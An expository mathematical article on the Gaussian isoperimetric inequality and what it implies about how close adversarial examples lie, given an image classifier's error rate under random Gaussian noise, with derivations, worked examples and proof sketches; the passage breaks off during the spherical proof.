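# The Gaussian isoperimetric bound on adversarial distance: what a classifier's error rate under random noise implies

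## Error sets, Gaussian noise and adversarial distance

The Gaussian isoperimetric bound on adversarial distance is a theorem about classifiers, the programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. It relates how often a classifier gets a picture wrong after random noise is added to the size of the smallest deliberate change that produces a wrong answer. According to the theorem, if a classifier of any design errs on even 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie close to an error, within 2.33 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single pixel value.

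Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deliberate changes too small for a person to notice could make accurate image-recognition networks give wrong labels. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. More than a decade of work has not eliminated them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a standard network that correctly labels 94.78% of ordinary test pictures, but 0% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white.

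### Pictures as points

A digital picture is a list of n numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the picture is a point in an n-dimensional space. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, are 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so n is 3,072. Pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection, usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes n 150,528. A classifier assigns a label to every point in the space, including the vast majority that look like static to a person. The surfaces where the label changes make up its decision boundary.

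Distance here means straight-line (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The 8/255 limit above instead applies to the largest change in any one coordinate. For scale, an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 picture are √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart, and two pictures of pure random static are about 22.6 apart. Brightening every value by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, moves a picture by 0.55.

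### Which points count as errors

Papers on adversarial examples often don't state which of several definitions they use. Diochnos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), set out three. Under "prediction change", an altered input is adversarial if the classifier labels it differently from the original input. Under "corrupted instance", it is adversarial if the classifier's label differs from the original input's true label. Under "error region", it is adversarial if the classifier's label differs from the altered input's own true label. The error-region definition is closest to the everyday meaning of a mistake, but researchers can rarely measure it because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, altered inputs usually come without labels of their own.

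Work on the Gaussian bound follows the corrupted-instance convention. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, assume throughout that a noisy picture keeps the label of the clean picture it came from. If the classifier labels a clean input x₀ correctly, the error set E is the set of all points to which it gives any other label. The prediction-change definition gives the same set, because the classifier's label for x₀ is the correct one.

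The error set therefore depends on the clean input x₀. If x₀ is a photograph of a cat, E contains everything the classifier does not call a cat, including photographs of dogs that it labels correctly. This is not a problem when only points near x₀ matter, because real photographs of dogs are far from x₀. The adversarial distance of a point x, written d(x, E), is the distance from x to the nearest point of E. The theorem gives a guarantee about this distance for noisy copies of x₀, but not for x₀ itself.

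It seems reasonable to let a noisy copy keep the clean label when a person can still recognize what the image shows. For example, a grainy photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) call the idea that small changes almost never alter the true label the "proximity assumption", and note that it makes the three definitions nearly equivalent for an accurate classifier.

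The convention of keeping the original label fails once the noise destroys the image's content. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the results were hardly readable. If a person cannot tell a 3 from an 8, it makes little sense to expect the classifier to give the original label. The theorem still holds, because it is about sets of points, but E can no longer reasonably be called a set of errors.

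A deliberate change can make an image's original label wrong at a shorter length than random noise would. A change of length 5 can turn 25 pixel values from fully black to fully white, which may be enough to add a stroke to a small picture of a handwritten digit and make it a different digit. Random noise of the same length, spread over thousands of pixel values, adds only a light grain. Keeping the original label is therefore safest when the noise leaves the image easy to recognize and the nearest errors are a short distance away.

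### Gaussian noise and how long it is

To make a noisy copy, draw n independent numbers z₁, …, zₙ from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), multiply each by a noise level σ, and add them to the coordinates of the clean input:

x = x₀ + σz.

The noise error rate μ is the probability that a noisy copy of a picture lands in the error set E. If a classifier mislabels about 10 of every 1,000 noisy copies of one photograph, μ is about 0.01 for that photograph at that noise level. Each picture has its own μ, which is different from the classifier's error rate over a collection of test pictures.

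The probability density of z depends only on its length, so the noise is isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. The component of the noise along any fixed direction, such as a single pixel value or a diagonal across all of them, is therefore normal with standard deviation σ. This reduces some questions about 3,072-dimensional noise to one-dimensional normal probabilities.

Those probabilities come from the function Φ. For a number t, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t:

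Φ(t) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−u²/2) du, with the integral running from −∞ to t.

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and returns the point on the bell curve with that much probability to its left. This point is negative for probabilities below one half, which is why the bound −σΦ⁻¹(μ) has a minus sign.

| Probability μ | Φ⁻¹(μ) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.28 |
| 0.01 | −2.33 |
| 0.001 | −3.09 |
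| 0.0001 | −3.72 |

The right-hand column changes slowly. Reducing the probability a hundredfold, from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, lowers Φ⁻¹ only from −2.33 to −3.72.

The length of the whole noise vector grows with the dimension n, unlike its component in a fixed direction. The squared length is σ²(z₁² + … + zₙ²). Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum in brackets has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). The ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(2/n), which shrinks as n grows. The length of the noise is therefore close to σ√n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ however large n is.

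Ford and colleagues work through the case σ = 0.1. In three dimensions, the typical length of a noise vector, σ√n, is about 0.17, but this is only a loose guide because 95% of noise vectors have lengths between roughly 0.05 and 0.31. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the typical length is 5.54, and 95% of noise vectors have lengths between about 5.40 and 5.68. Nearly all the noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell around the clean input. Almost none are near the centre, even though the noise density is highest there, because a high-dimensional space has too little volume close to a given point for the higher density to compensate.

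### Half-spaces and neighbourhoods

The simplest error set has a flat boundary. A two-class linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a hyperplane, the n-dimensional equivalent of a line in the plane or a flat sheet in ordinary space. Everything on one side of a hyperplane is a half-space, which can be written as the set of points x with w·x ≥ b, where w is a vector of length 1 and b is a number. If the clean input lies on one side of a linear classifier's boundary, the error set is the half-space on the other side.

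The other geometrical notion is the r-neighbourhood of a set E, written E_r, which contains all points within distance r of E, including E itself. The neighbourhood of a half-space is a bigger half-space, with its boundary moved outwards by r. For a complicated E, the neighbourhood can grow in complicated ways as separate pieces expand and merge.

A point has an adversarial distance of at most r exactly when it belongs to the neighbourhood E_r, apart from a technicality about points on the edge. The chance that a noisy copy lies within r of an error is therefore the Gaussian probability of E_r. This probability equals the noise error rate μ at r = 0 and rises as r increases. The median adversarial distance of the noisy copies is the value of r at which it reaches one half.

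Showing that neighbourhoods cannot grow too slowly is therefore enough to show that errors must be close. The word "isoperimetric" comes from the classical problem of finding the shape with the shortest perimeter for a given area, and the answer is a disc. When Gaussian probability replaces area, the answer is a half-space. Of all sets with the same probability, a half-space has the least probable r-neighbourhood for every r. The bound follows from calculating how far a half-space must grow to reach a probability of one half.

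### Large random changes and small chosen ones

Adversarial examples looked so strange because of how they compared with random noise. Szegedy and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. One network made no errors under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, but it misclassified every image under adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel. The noise had a length of about 2.8, and the adversarial changes had an average length of about 1.6.

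The gap is much wider in larger pictures. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a picture of a panda, which moves the picture a distance of about 31. An ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies a miniature poodle. The researchers then searched for a picture that the classifier would mislabel as a poodle and found one at distance 0.189 from the clean picture, more than 160 times closer than a typical noisy copy. When they allowed any wrong label, they found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024.

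Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes, rather than fixing a noise level. They proved that where the decision boundary is nearly flat, this distance is about √n times the distance to the nearest error, up to constant factors, where n is the number of input dimensions. For ImageNet images, √n is roughly 400. In their example, a random change and an adversarial change each made a network classify a cauliflower as an artichoke, but only the random change was plainly visible.

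Recent measurements suggest that nearby errors belong to broad regions, contrary to an early explanation that adversarial examples occupy tiny isolated pockets, scattered so thinly that random noise almost never hits one. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for a series of mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was as near as possible. They then measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of those directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, up to 50 of them, whereas isolated pockets would have left large gaps. The result does not describe the boundary in general, because the 50 directions are a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space and were chosen because the boundary was close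 in them.

Random noise should occasionally land in a broad region of errors, and it does. Ford and colleagues found that even a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy pictures mislabelled 22.5% of the test pictures under noise with σ = 0.15. We can then ask what distance to the nearest errors we should expect, given the error rate under random noise.

### Origins of the result

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is much older than the puzzle of adversarial examples. Sudakov and Tsirel'son published it in Russian in a Leningrad seminar series, in *Extremal properties of semi-spaces for spherically symmetrical measures* (1974). Borell proved it independently in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space* (1975), in a form that also covers infinitely many dimensions, and used it to study Brownian motion, the random path of a drifting particle. Four decades later, Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi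 and Pascal Frossard compared random and chosen changes for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). In one example with 2,500 dimensions, they found robustness to random noise at least 15 times greater than robustness to chosen changes. The 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues extended the comparison to curved boundaries. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi used the Gaussian inequality as their main tool to study pictures that a smooth function generates from Gaussian random numbers. In 2019, Ford and colleagues applied it to the noise around a single real picture and compared the resulting bound with the distances they measured in trained networks. They credited Borell for the inequality and earlier work by Fawzi and co-authors for the linear case.

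## The bound, first for linear classifiers and then for any error set

For a two-class linear classifier with error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the distance from the clean input to the nearest error is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The same quantity is an upper bound on the median distance from noisy copies of the input to the nearest error for every other classifier.

### A flat boundary

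Suppose the error set E is the half-space w·x ≥ b, where w has length 1, and the clean input x₀ lies outside it, so w·x₀ < b. If the classifier's weight vector has another length, dividing the weights and the threshold by that length gives the same half-space.

Adding a change v to x₀ raises the total w·x₀ by w·v. This increase is at most the length of v, and it equals the length of v only when v points along w. The shortest route to an error therefore runs straight along w, and its length is the amount by which the total falls short of the threshold:

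d(x₀, E) = b − w·x₀.

A noisy copy x₀ + σz has the total w·x₀ + σ(w·z). The term w·z is the component of z along the fixed direction w, so it is a standard normal variable. The rest of the noise, in the n − 1 directions perpendicular to w, moves the copy parallel to the boundary, so it does not affect the copy's label.

With d short for d(x₀, E), the noisy copy is an error when σ(w·z) ≥ d. The bell curve is symmetric, so the probability of this is

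μ = P[w·z ≥ d/σ] = Φ(−d/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and multiplying by −σ gives the linear formula:

d(x₀, E) = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues state the relation in this exact form. The earlier result by Fawzi and colleagues on random directions is looser, since it holds only up to constant factors and with high probability. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, project the noise onto w as above, but use simple estimates of the normal probability instead of inverting it.

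Ford and colleagues use σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01 as their example. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies has an error at distance 0.1 × 2.326 ≈ 0.233 from the clean input.

Two artificial classifiers of CIFAR-10 pictures illustrate this distance. The first misclassifies a picture when its average brightness is too high, so all 3,072 of its weights are equal. A change of length 0.233 along w brightens every value by 0.0042, about one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The noise typically changes a single value by about 25 steps, but the increases and decreases nearly cancel over the whole picture, so the average brightness varies with a standard deviation of only 0.0018. The classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the ones whose average brightness rises by more than 0.0042.

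The second classifier uses only one of the 3,072 pixel values. It also errs on 1% of noisy copies if its threshold is 0.233 above the clean value. A person might notice the change to that single value more easily than a slight brightening of the whole picture, but the two changes have the same length because the formula does not depend on the direction of w.

The result also doesn't depend on the noise level. The classifiers in the example err on about 12% of noisy copies at σ = 0.2 and on fewer than two in a million at σ = 0.05, and the formula gives 0.233 in both cases. When the boundary is curved, different noise levels generally give different values of −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

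With more than two classes, a linear classifier's error set is a union of half-spaces. A ten-class linear classifier computes ten totals and chooses the label with the largest. For each of the nine wrong labels, the points where that label's total is at least as large as the correct label's form a half-space. The nearest half-space has probability Φ(−d/σ), so the error rate μ is at least Φ(−d/σ). None of the nine is closer than d, so μ is at most 9Φ(−d/σ). If μ is 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is between 0.233 and 0.306 from the clean input.

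### Any error set

A neural network's decision boundary is curved and may have many separate pieces, so the network's error rate under noise does not determine the distance to the nearest error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still gives an upper bound on the distance, but it is measured from a typical noisy copy of the input instead of the clean input.

Let x be a noisy copy of x₀ at noise level σ. Let E be any measurable set, and let μ, the probability that x lies in E, be strictly between 0 and 1. Then for every r ≥ 0,

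P[d(x, E) ≤ r] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

"Measurable" means that the set has a well-defined probability. Classifiers built from ordinary arithmetic all meet this condition.

Mathematicians usually state the theorem for standard normal vectors, which have mean 0 and σ = 1. Latała, in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, compares a set with a half-space of the same probability, Φ(a). The half-space's t-neighbourhood has probability Φ(a + t), and the set's t-neighbourhood is at least as probable. Subtracting x₀ from every point and dividing by σ turns the noisy copies into standard normal vectors and a neighbourhood of radius r into one of radius r/σ. Setting a = Φ⁻¹(μ) and t = r/σ then gives the inequality above.

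The right-hand side is the probability of the r-neighbourhood when E is a half-space. If this half-space is at distance d from x₀ and r ≤ d, its r-neighbourhood is a half-space at distance d − r. By the calculation for linear classifiers, this larger half-space has probability Φ(−(d − r)/σ), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ). No other set of probability μ can have a less probable r-neighbourhood, according to the theorem, and the next section explains the geometric reasons.

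Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides makes the inequality easier to read:

Φ⁻¹(P[d(x, E) ≤ r]) ≥ Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ.

Each increase of σ in the radius raises the guaranteed value of Φ⁻¹ by one. For an error rate of 1%, this value starts at −2.33. At a radius of σ it is −1.33, which corresponds to a probability of 9.2%. At 2σ it is −0.33 (37%), and at 3σ it is 0.67 (75%).

The bound also has a version for very small radii. Liehr (2026), in *Cheeger's isoperimetric problem for Gaussian mixtures*, divides the probability of a thin layer around a set by the layer's thickness. For standard normal vectors, as the layer gets thinner this ratio cannot fall below φ(Φ⁻¹(μ)), where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. Only half-spaces attain this minimum. Latała describes this version and the one for neighbourhoods of any radius as equivalent. When μ is 0.01, the minimum is 0.0267. In the example with σ = 0.1,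 widening the error set by 0.001 therefore raises its probability from 1% to at least about 1.027%.

The error set is no longer a half-space if the brightness classifier errs when the picture is either too bright or too dark, by equal amounts. If μ is still 0.01, each side contributes 0.5%, and each boundary is 2.576σ, or 0.258, from the clean input. By the theorem, at least 9.2% of noisy copies lie within 0.1 of an error, and the true figure is 11.5%. The median adversarial distance of the noisy copies is 0.190, compared with 0.233 for the one-sided classifier. The linear formula no longer holds for the clean input, whose distance from an error is 0.258, more than the 0.233 the formula gives.

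The theorem makes no assumptions about how the classifier works or was trained. The classifier's boundary need not be smooth, and its errors may form one region or many separate ones. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* contrasts this generality with earlier limits on robustness that covered only particular families, such as linear and quadratic classifiers. The number of dimensions also does not appear in the inequality. *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) emphasizes this property of the original results from the 1970s.

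The theorem requires Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, and it uses the true value of μ, which an experimenter can only estimate.

The theorem in the appendix to the preprint by Ford and colleagues has two misprints. The definition of Φ has exp(x²/2) where it should have exp(−x²/2). Without the minus sign the integral is infinite, so Φ would not be a probability. The inequality has x drawn from p, the paper's symbol for the distribution of natural pictures, where it should have x drawn from the Gaussian distribution q. Taken literally, the result would then be about clean pictures instead of noisy copies. The main text has both symbols right.

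### The median and other fractions

Let m be the median adversarial distance of the noisy copies.

If μ ≥ 1/2, at least half of the noisy copies are already in the error set, so their distance to it is zero and m = 0.

If μ is below 1/2, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, and r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is a positive distance. Put this value of r into the theorem:

P[d(x, E) ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) − Φ⁻¹(μ)).

The two terms on the right cancel, leaving Φ(0), which is 1/2. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, and so

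m ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This isoperimetric bound caps the median distance from a noisy copy to the error set. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01 the cap is 0.233, the same number that the linear formula gave for the distance from the clean input. The two agree because the noise component w·z is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the noisy copies are closer to the flat boundary than x₀ and half are farther away. The median distance of the copies is therefore the distance of x₀ itself. For other error sets the two distances can differ, and the theorem limits only the median for the noisy copies.

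The bound still holds if we know only that the error rate is at least μ, because a higher error rate can only lower it. If μ is zero, the theorem gives no bound. The classifier could still err at isolated points, which random noise has zero probability of hitting, and those points could be at any distance.

The same method works for fractions other than one half. To cover a fraction 1 − δ of the noisy copies, choose r so that the right-hand side of the theorem equals 1 − δ:

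Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

Solving for r gives

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) − Φ⁻¹(μ)).

For 90% coverage, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.282, so the radius in the example is 0.1 × (1.282 + 2.326) ≈ 0.361. The table gives other values for σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01.

| Distance r from a noisy copy | Fraction of noisy copies with an error within r |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | at least 9.2% |
| 0.2 | at least 37% |
| 0.233 | at least 50% |
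| 0.3 | at least 75% |
| 0.361 | at least 90% |
| 0.465 | at least 99% |

At an error rate of 1%, covering 99% of the noisy copies instead of half only doubles the radius. The factor is exactly two because Φ⁻¹(0.99) = −Φ⁻¹(0.01). For any error rate μ below one half, a radius of −2σΦ⁻¹(μ) covers all but a fraction μ of the noisy copies.

The mean distance also has a cap. The mean of a distance is the area under the curve that shows, for each r, the probability of a distance greater than r. The theorem limits the height of this curve everywhere, and adding up the limits gives a mean of at most

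σ(φ(Φ⁻¹(μ)) − (1 − μ)Φ⁻¹(μ)).

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* uses the same integral to bound average robustness for artificially generated images. In this example, the upper bound on the mean distance to the nearest error is 0.2330, barely above the 0.2326 for the median. The noisy copies far from any error are therefore too few, or not far enough away, to raise the mean much.

### How slowly the cap grows

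A classifier with fewer errors under noise has only a slightly higher cap. In the next table, the second column gives the cap in units of the noise level, the third converts it to a distance for σ = 0.1, and the last two give simple estimates of the second column.

| Noise error rate μ | −Φ⁻¹(μ) | Cap for σ = 0.1 | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.128 | 1.11 | 2.15 |
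| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.233 | 2.27 | 3.03 |
| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 0.309 | 3.06 | 3.72 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 0.475 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 0.600 | 5.99 | 6.44 |

Cutting the error rate from one in ten to one in a billion, a factor of a hundred million, raises the upper bound on adversarial distance less than fivefold.

The reason is the shape of the bell curve. Its height at t is proportional to exp(−t²/2), and the probability beyond t shrinks at nearly the same rate. For that probability to equal μ, t²/2 must be roughly ln(1/μ), where ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for t gives √(2 ln(1/μ)), which is the upper estimate in the table. Franceschi and colleagues use the inequality behind it: a standard normal variable exceeds a positive number t with probability at most exp(−t²/2). Combined with the isoperimetric bound, it gives a cap that needs no table of the normal distribution:

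m ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/μ)).

This version always holds but is somewhat loose. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, it gives an upper bound of 0.303 on the median distance instead of 0.233.

The lower estimate comes from *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. Its proof shows that, for μ of at most 1/5,

−Φ⁻¹(μ) ≥ √(2 ln(1/μ) − ln(4π ln(1/μ))).

The subtracted term is the logarithm of a logarithm, so it grows much more slowly than 2 ln(1/μ), and √(2 ln(1/μ)) gives the correct growth rate as μ approaches zero. At an error rate of one in a billion, the lower estimate is within 0.01 of the exact value.

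Each tenfold cut in the error rate also raises the cap by less than the one before. At σ = 0.1, going from 10% to 1% raises it by 0.104, going from 1% to 0.1% raises it by 0.076, and going from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ raises it by only 0.039. When t is large, dividing μ by ten adds about ln 10, or 2.3, to t²/2, which increases t by about 2.3/t.

To double the cap in the example from 0.233 to 0.465 at the same noise level, the classifier would have to reduce its errors from one in a hundred to about 1.6 in a million, a factor of roughly 6,000. But the cap is proportional to σ, so a classifier that keeps its error rate at 1% when the noise is twice as strong also has a cap of 0.465, although that cap applies to the noisier copies.

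### What a given distance requires

The bound also tells us how rare errors must be if noisy copies are to be a given distance from them. Suppose the median adversarial distance is at least r. The isoperimetric bound then requires

r ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Dividing by −σ reverses the inequality and gives Φ⁻¹(μ) ≤ −r/σ. Since Φ is an increasing function, applying it to both sides preserves the direction:

μ ≤ Φ(−r/σ).

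For σ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the limit is Φ(−5), or about one error in 3.5 million noisy copies. Ford and colleagues measured much higher rates in a CIFAR-10 network that they trained and tested on noise of this strength. For about 40% of the test pictures, the network misclassified at least one noisy copy in a thousand. By the table above, the median noisy copy of each of those pictures is within 0.309 of an error, so the median distance cannot be 0.5.

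A median of 0.5 still allows half the noisy copies to be closer than that. If no more than a fraction δ may lie within r of an error, the theorem gives a stricter condition:

μ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) − r/σ).

For σ = 0.1, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the classifier may err on at most about 1.7 noisy copies in ten billion.

Ford and colleagues consider a larger distance for ImageNet pictures, with σ = 0.6 and r = 5, and report that the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵. That is correct but loose, since the formula gives Φ(−8.33), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The noise has a standard deviation of more than half the range from black to white. By comparison, a change of length 5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture alters each one by only about three steps out of 256. Ford and colleagues also searched for the changes of limited length that most damaged a standard score of visual similarity, and found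 that below a length of 5 even these were almost imperceptible.

Actual networks have error rates far above the required one. The ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise at σ = 0.6 labelled 59.7% of test pictures correctly under the same noise. Noise didn't cause all of its mistakes, because it also mislabelled 26.7% of the clean test pictures. But even if it mislabelled only one in a million noisy copies of a particular picture, the cap for that picture would be 0.6 × 4.75 ≈ 2.9, well below 5.

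A low error rate is necessary for a large median distance, but it does not guarantee one. For example, a classifier's errors could form parallel sheets 0.02 apart, each two billionths thick. Noise at σ = 0.1 would hit a sheet about once in ten million tries, so the isoperimetric bound would allow a median distance of up to 0.52. But no point would be more than 0.01 from an error, and the median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error would be about 0.005.

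## Why half-spaces have the smallest neighbourhoods

The isoperimetric bound holds because, among sets of equal Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain probability most slowly as they expand. When sets are measured by ordinary area or volume instead, discs and balls grow most slowly.

### From discs to half-planes

The classical result for discs extends to n dimensions: a ball has the smallest surface area for its volume, according to *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler*. Latała states the corresponding fact about neighbourhoods: if a set has the same volume as a ball of radius R, its r-neighbourhood has at least the volume of a ball of radius R + r.

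A disc has the same area and perimeter wherever it lies in the plane, but its Gaussian probability depends on its position because the density falls off in every direction from the centre of the noise. When a set expands, a stretch of boundary near the centre adds much more probability than an equally long stretch farther out.

In the plane with σ = 1, a disc of radius 0.142 around the centre of the noise has a probability of 1%, and so does a half-plane whose edge is 2.33 from the centre. To compare their boundaries fairly, we weight each piece of boundary by the density there. The weighted perimeter is 0.140 for the disc and 0.0267 for the half-plane. The half-plane has the smaller value even though its edge is infinitely long, because the density is just 6.7% of its maximum at the point of the edge nearest the centre and drops quickly in both directions along the edge.

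If the disc moves outwards, it must expand to keep its probability at 1%. Its far side soon lies where the density is negligible, and its near side becomes straighter. As its radius grows without limit, the disc turns into the half-plane.

When two or more coordinates are independent draws from one symmetric distribution, half-spaces perpendicular to the axes always have the least weighted perimeter if and only if that distribution is normal, according to *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (2014).

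### Boundary measure and the isoperimetric profile

From here on, take σ = 1, measure positions from the clean input, and write γ(E) for the probability that a standard normal vector z lands in E. The Gaussian boundary measure of E is the rate at which this probability grows when the set starts to expand:

γ⁺(E) = lim inf (γ(E_h) − γ(E))/h, as h → 0.

The definition uses the lower limit (lim inf) because the ratio may not converge for very irregular sets. For a set with a smooth boundary, γ⁺(E) is the weighted perimeter from the example above.

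O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, relates the boundary measure γ⁺(E) to small changes in the noise. If z and z′ are independent standard normal noise vectors, the mixture z cos θ + z′ sin θ is also standard normal. For a small angle θ, the probability that exactly one of z and the mixture lies in E is about √(2/π) θ γ⁺(E), or 0.80 θ γ⁺(E). So if a classifier's error set has a small boundary measure, slightly changing the noise seldom affects whether the classifier's answer is right.

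For a half-space of probability μ, the h-neighbourhood has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + h). Differentiating at h = 0 gives its boundary measure, which mathematicians call the Gaussian isoperimetric profile:

I(μ) = φ(Φ⁻¹(μ)).

The boundary form of the theorem, which the previous section gave for thin layers, is that no set has less:

γ⁺(E) ≥ I(γ(E)).

Latała notes that mathematicians can determine the minimum boundary measure exactly for only a few probability distributions. The Gaussian is one of them.

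| Probability μ | Minimum boundary measure I(μ) | I(μ)/μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.175 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.0267 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.00337 | 3.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000396 | 3.96 |

The last column gives the minimum growth rate as a proportion of the set's size. A set of probability 0.0001 must start growing at a rate of at least 396% per unit of radius, against 80% for a set of probability one half. The rarer the errors, the faster the set containing them must grow relative to its size, which also shows why the cap grows so slowly.

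The profile also satisfies a simple differential equation. The derivative of Φ⁻¹(μ) is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(μ)), which equals 1/I(μ), and the derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t). The chain rule then gives I′(μ) = −Φ⁻¹(μ), and differentiating once more gives I″(μ) = −1/I(μ). Hence

I(μ) I″(μ) = −1.

Bobkov's proof, described below, depends on this equation.

### From thin layers to any distance

The boundary form covers only the first instant of growth. To reach a finite radius, let v(r) = γ(E_r). Expanding E_r by a further h produces E_{r+h}, so at almost every radius v′(r) is at least the boundary measure of E_r. The boundary inequality then gives v′(r) ≥ I(v(r)). Since the derivative of Φ⁻¹ is 1/I,

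d/dr Φ⁻¹(v(r)) = v′(r)/I(v(r)) ≥ 1.

Integrating from 0 to r gives

Φ⁻¹(γ(E_r)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(γ(E)) + r,

and applying Φ to both sides gives the neighbourhood form of the theorem. If v jumps at some radius, it jumps upwards, which only helps. Koirala (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian Isoperimetry Along a Ricci Flow*, uses the same integration for a family of distributions on curved spaces, with ordinary Gaussian noise as the flat case.

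Bobkov (1997), in *An Isoperimetric Inequality on the Discrete Cube*, extends the inequality from all small radii to large ones by expanding the set in small steps. This works because expanding a set by h₁ and then by h₂ has the same effect as expanding it by h₁ + h₂, and applying the lower bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + h) with h₁ and then h₂ gives the same value as applying it once with h₁ + h₂.

A half-space gains probability faster as its edge expands into denser regions. If it starts with probability 1%, it first gains 0.0267 per unit of radius, and the rate climbs to 0.399 by the time it reaches one half, at a radius of 2.33. At the initial rate, it would need a radius of 18.4 to get there.

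### A short proof of a weaker bound

Rotational symmetry of the noise is enough to prove a slightly weaker bound in a few lines, at least for sets with reasonably regular boundaries. Let E be such a set with probability μ, and draw two independent noise vectors z and z′. The probability that exactly one of them lies in E is 2μ(1 − μ).

Now travel from z to z′ along the arc z cos t + z′ sin t, where t runs from 0 to a right angle, in k equal steps of size θ = π/(2k). If only one end of the arc lies in E, then at least one step must start inside E and finish outside it, or the reverse. Every pair of neighbouring points on the arc has the same joint distribution, so every step has the same chance of doing this. That chance is therefore at least

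2μ(1 − μ)/k = 4μ(1 − μ)θ/π.

Let k grow, and use the relation between small changes in the noise and boundary measure. The result is

γ⁺(E) ≥ (4/√(2π)) μ(1 − μ) ≈ 1.60 μ(1 − μ).

O'Donnell presents the argument for sets of probability one half, where its lower limit on Gaussian surface area equals the true minimum, I(1/2) ≈ 0.399. For smaller sets the limit is below the true minimum. At μ = 0.01, for example, it is 0.0158, while the true minimum is 0.0267.

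Integrating the weaker inequality over r, in the same way as before, caps the median adversarial distance of noisy copies at

m ≤ 0.627 σ ln((1 − μ)/μ).

For an error rate of 1%, the short argument gives 2.88σ, compared with 2.33σ from the full theorem. The gap widens as errors become rarer. At one error in a million, the short argument gives 8.66σ and the full theorem 4.75σ.

### The original proof, by way of high-dimensional spheres

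The two original proofs, published in the 1970s by Sudakov and Tsirel'son and by Borell, assume an older theorem of Paul Lévy about spheres and transfer it to Gaussian noise. According to Lévy's theorem, caps have the smallest neighbourhoods of all subsets of a sphere's surface with the same area. A cap is the part of the surface on one side of a flat cut, like the region north of a line of latitude on a globe.

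The transfer starts with a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, where N is much larger than n. Choose a point uniformly at random on its surface and keep only its first n coordinates. Takatsu (2012), in *Isoperimetric profile of radial probability measures on Euclidean spaces*, calculates the density of the resulting n-dimensional point x. It is proportional to

(1 − |x|²/N)^((N − n − 2)/2),

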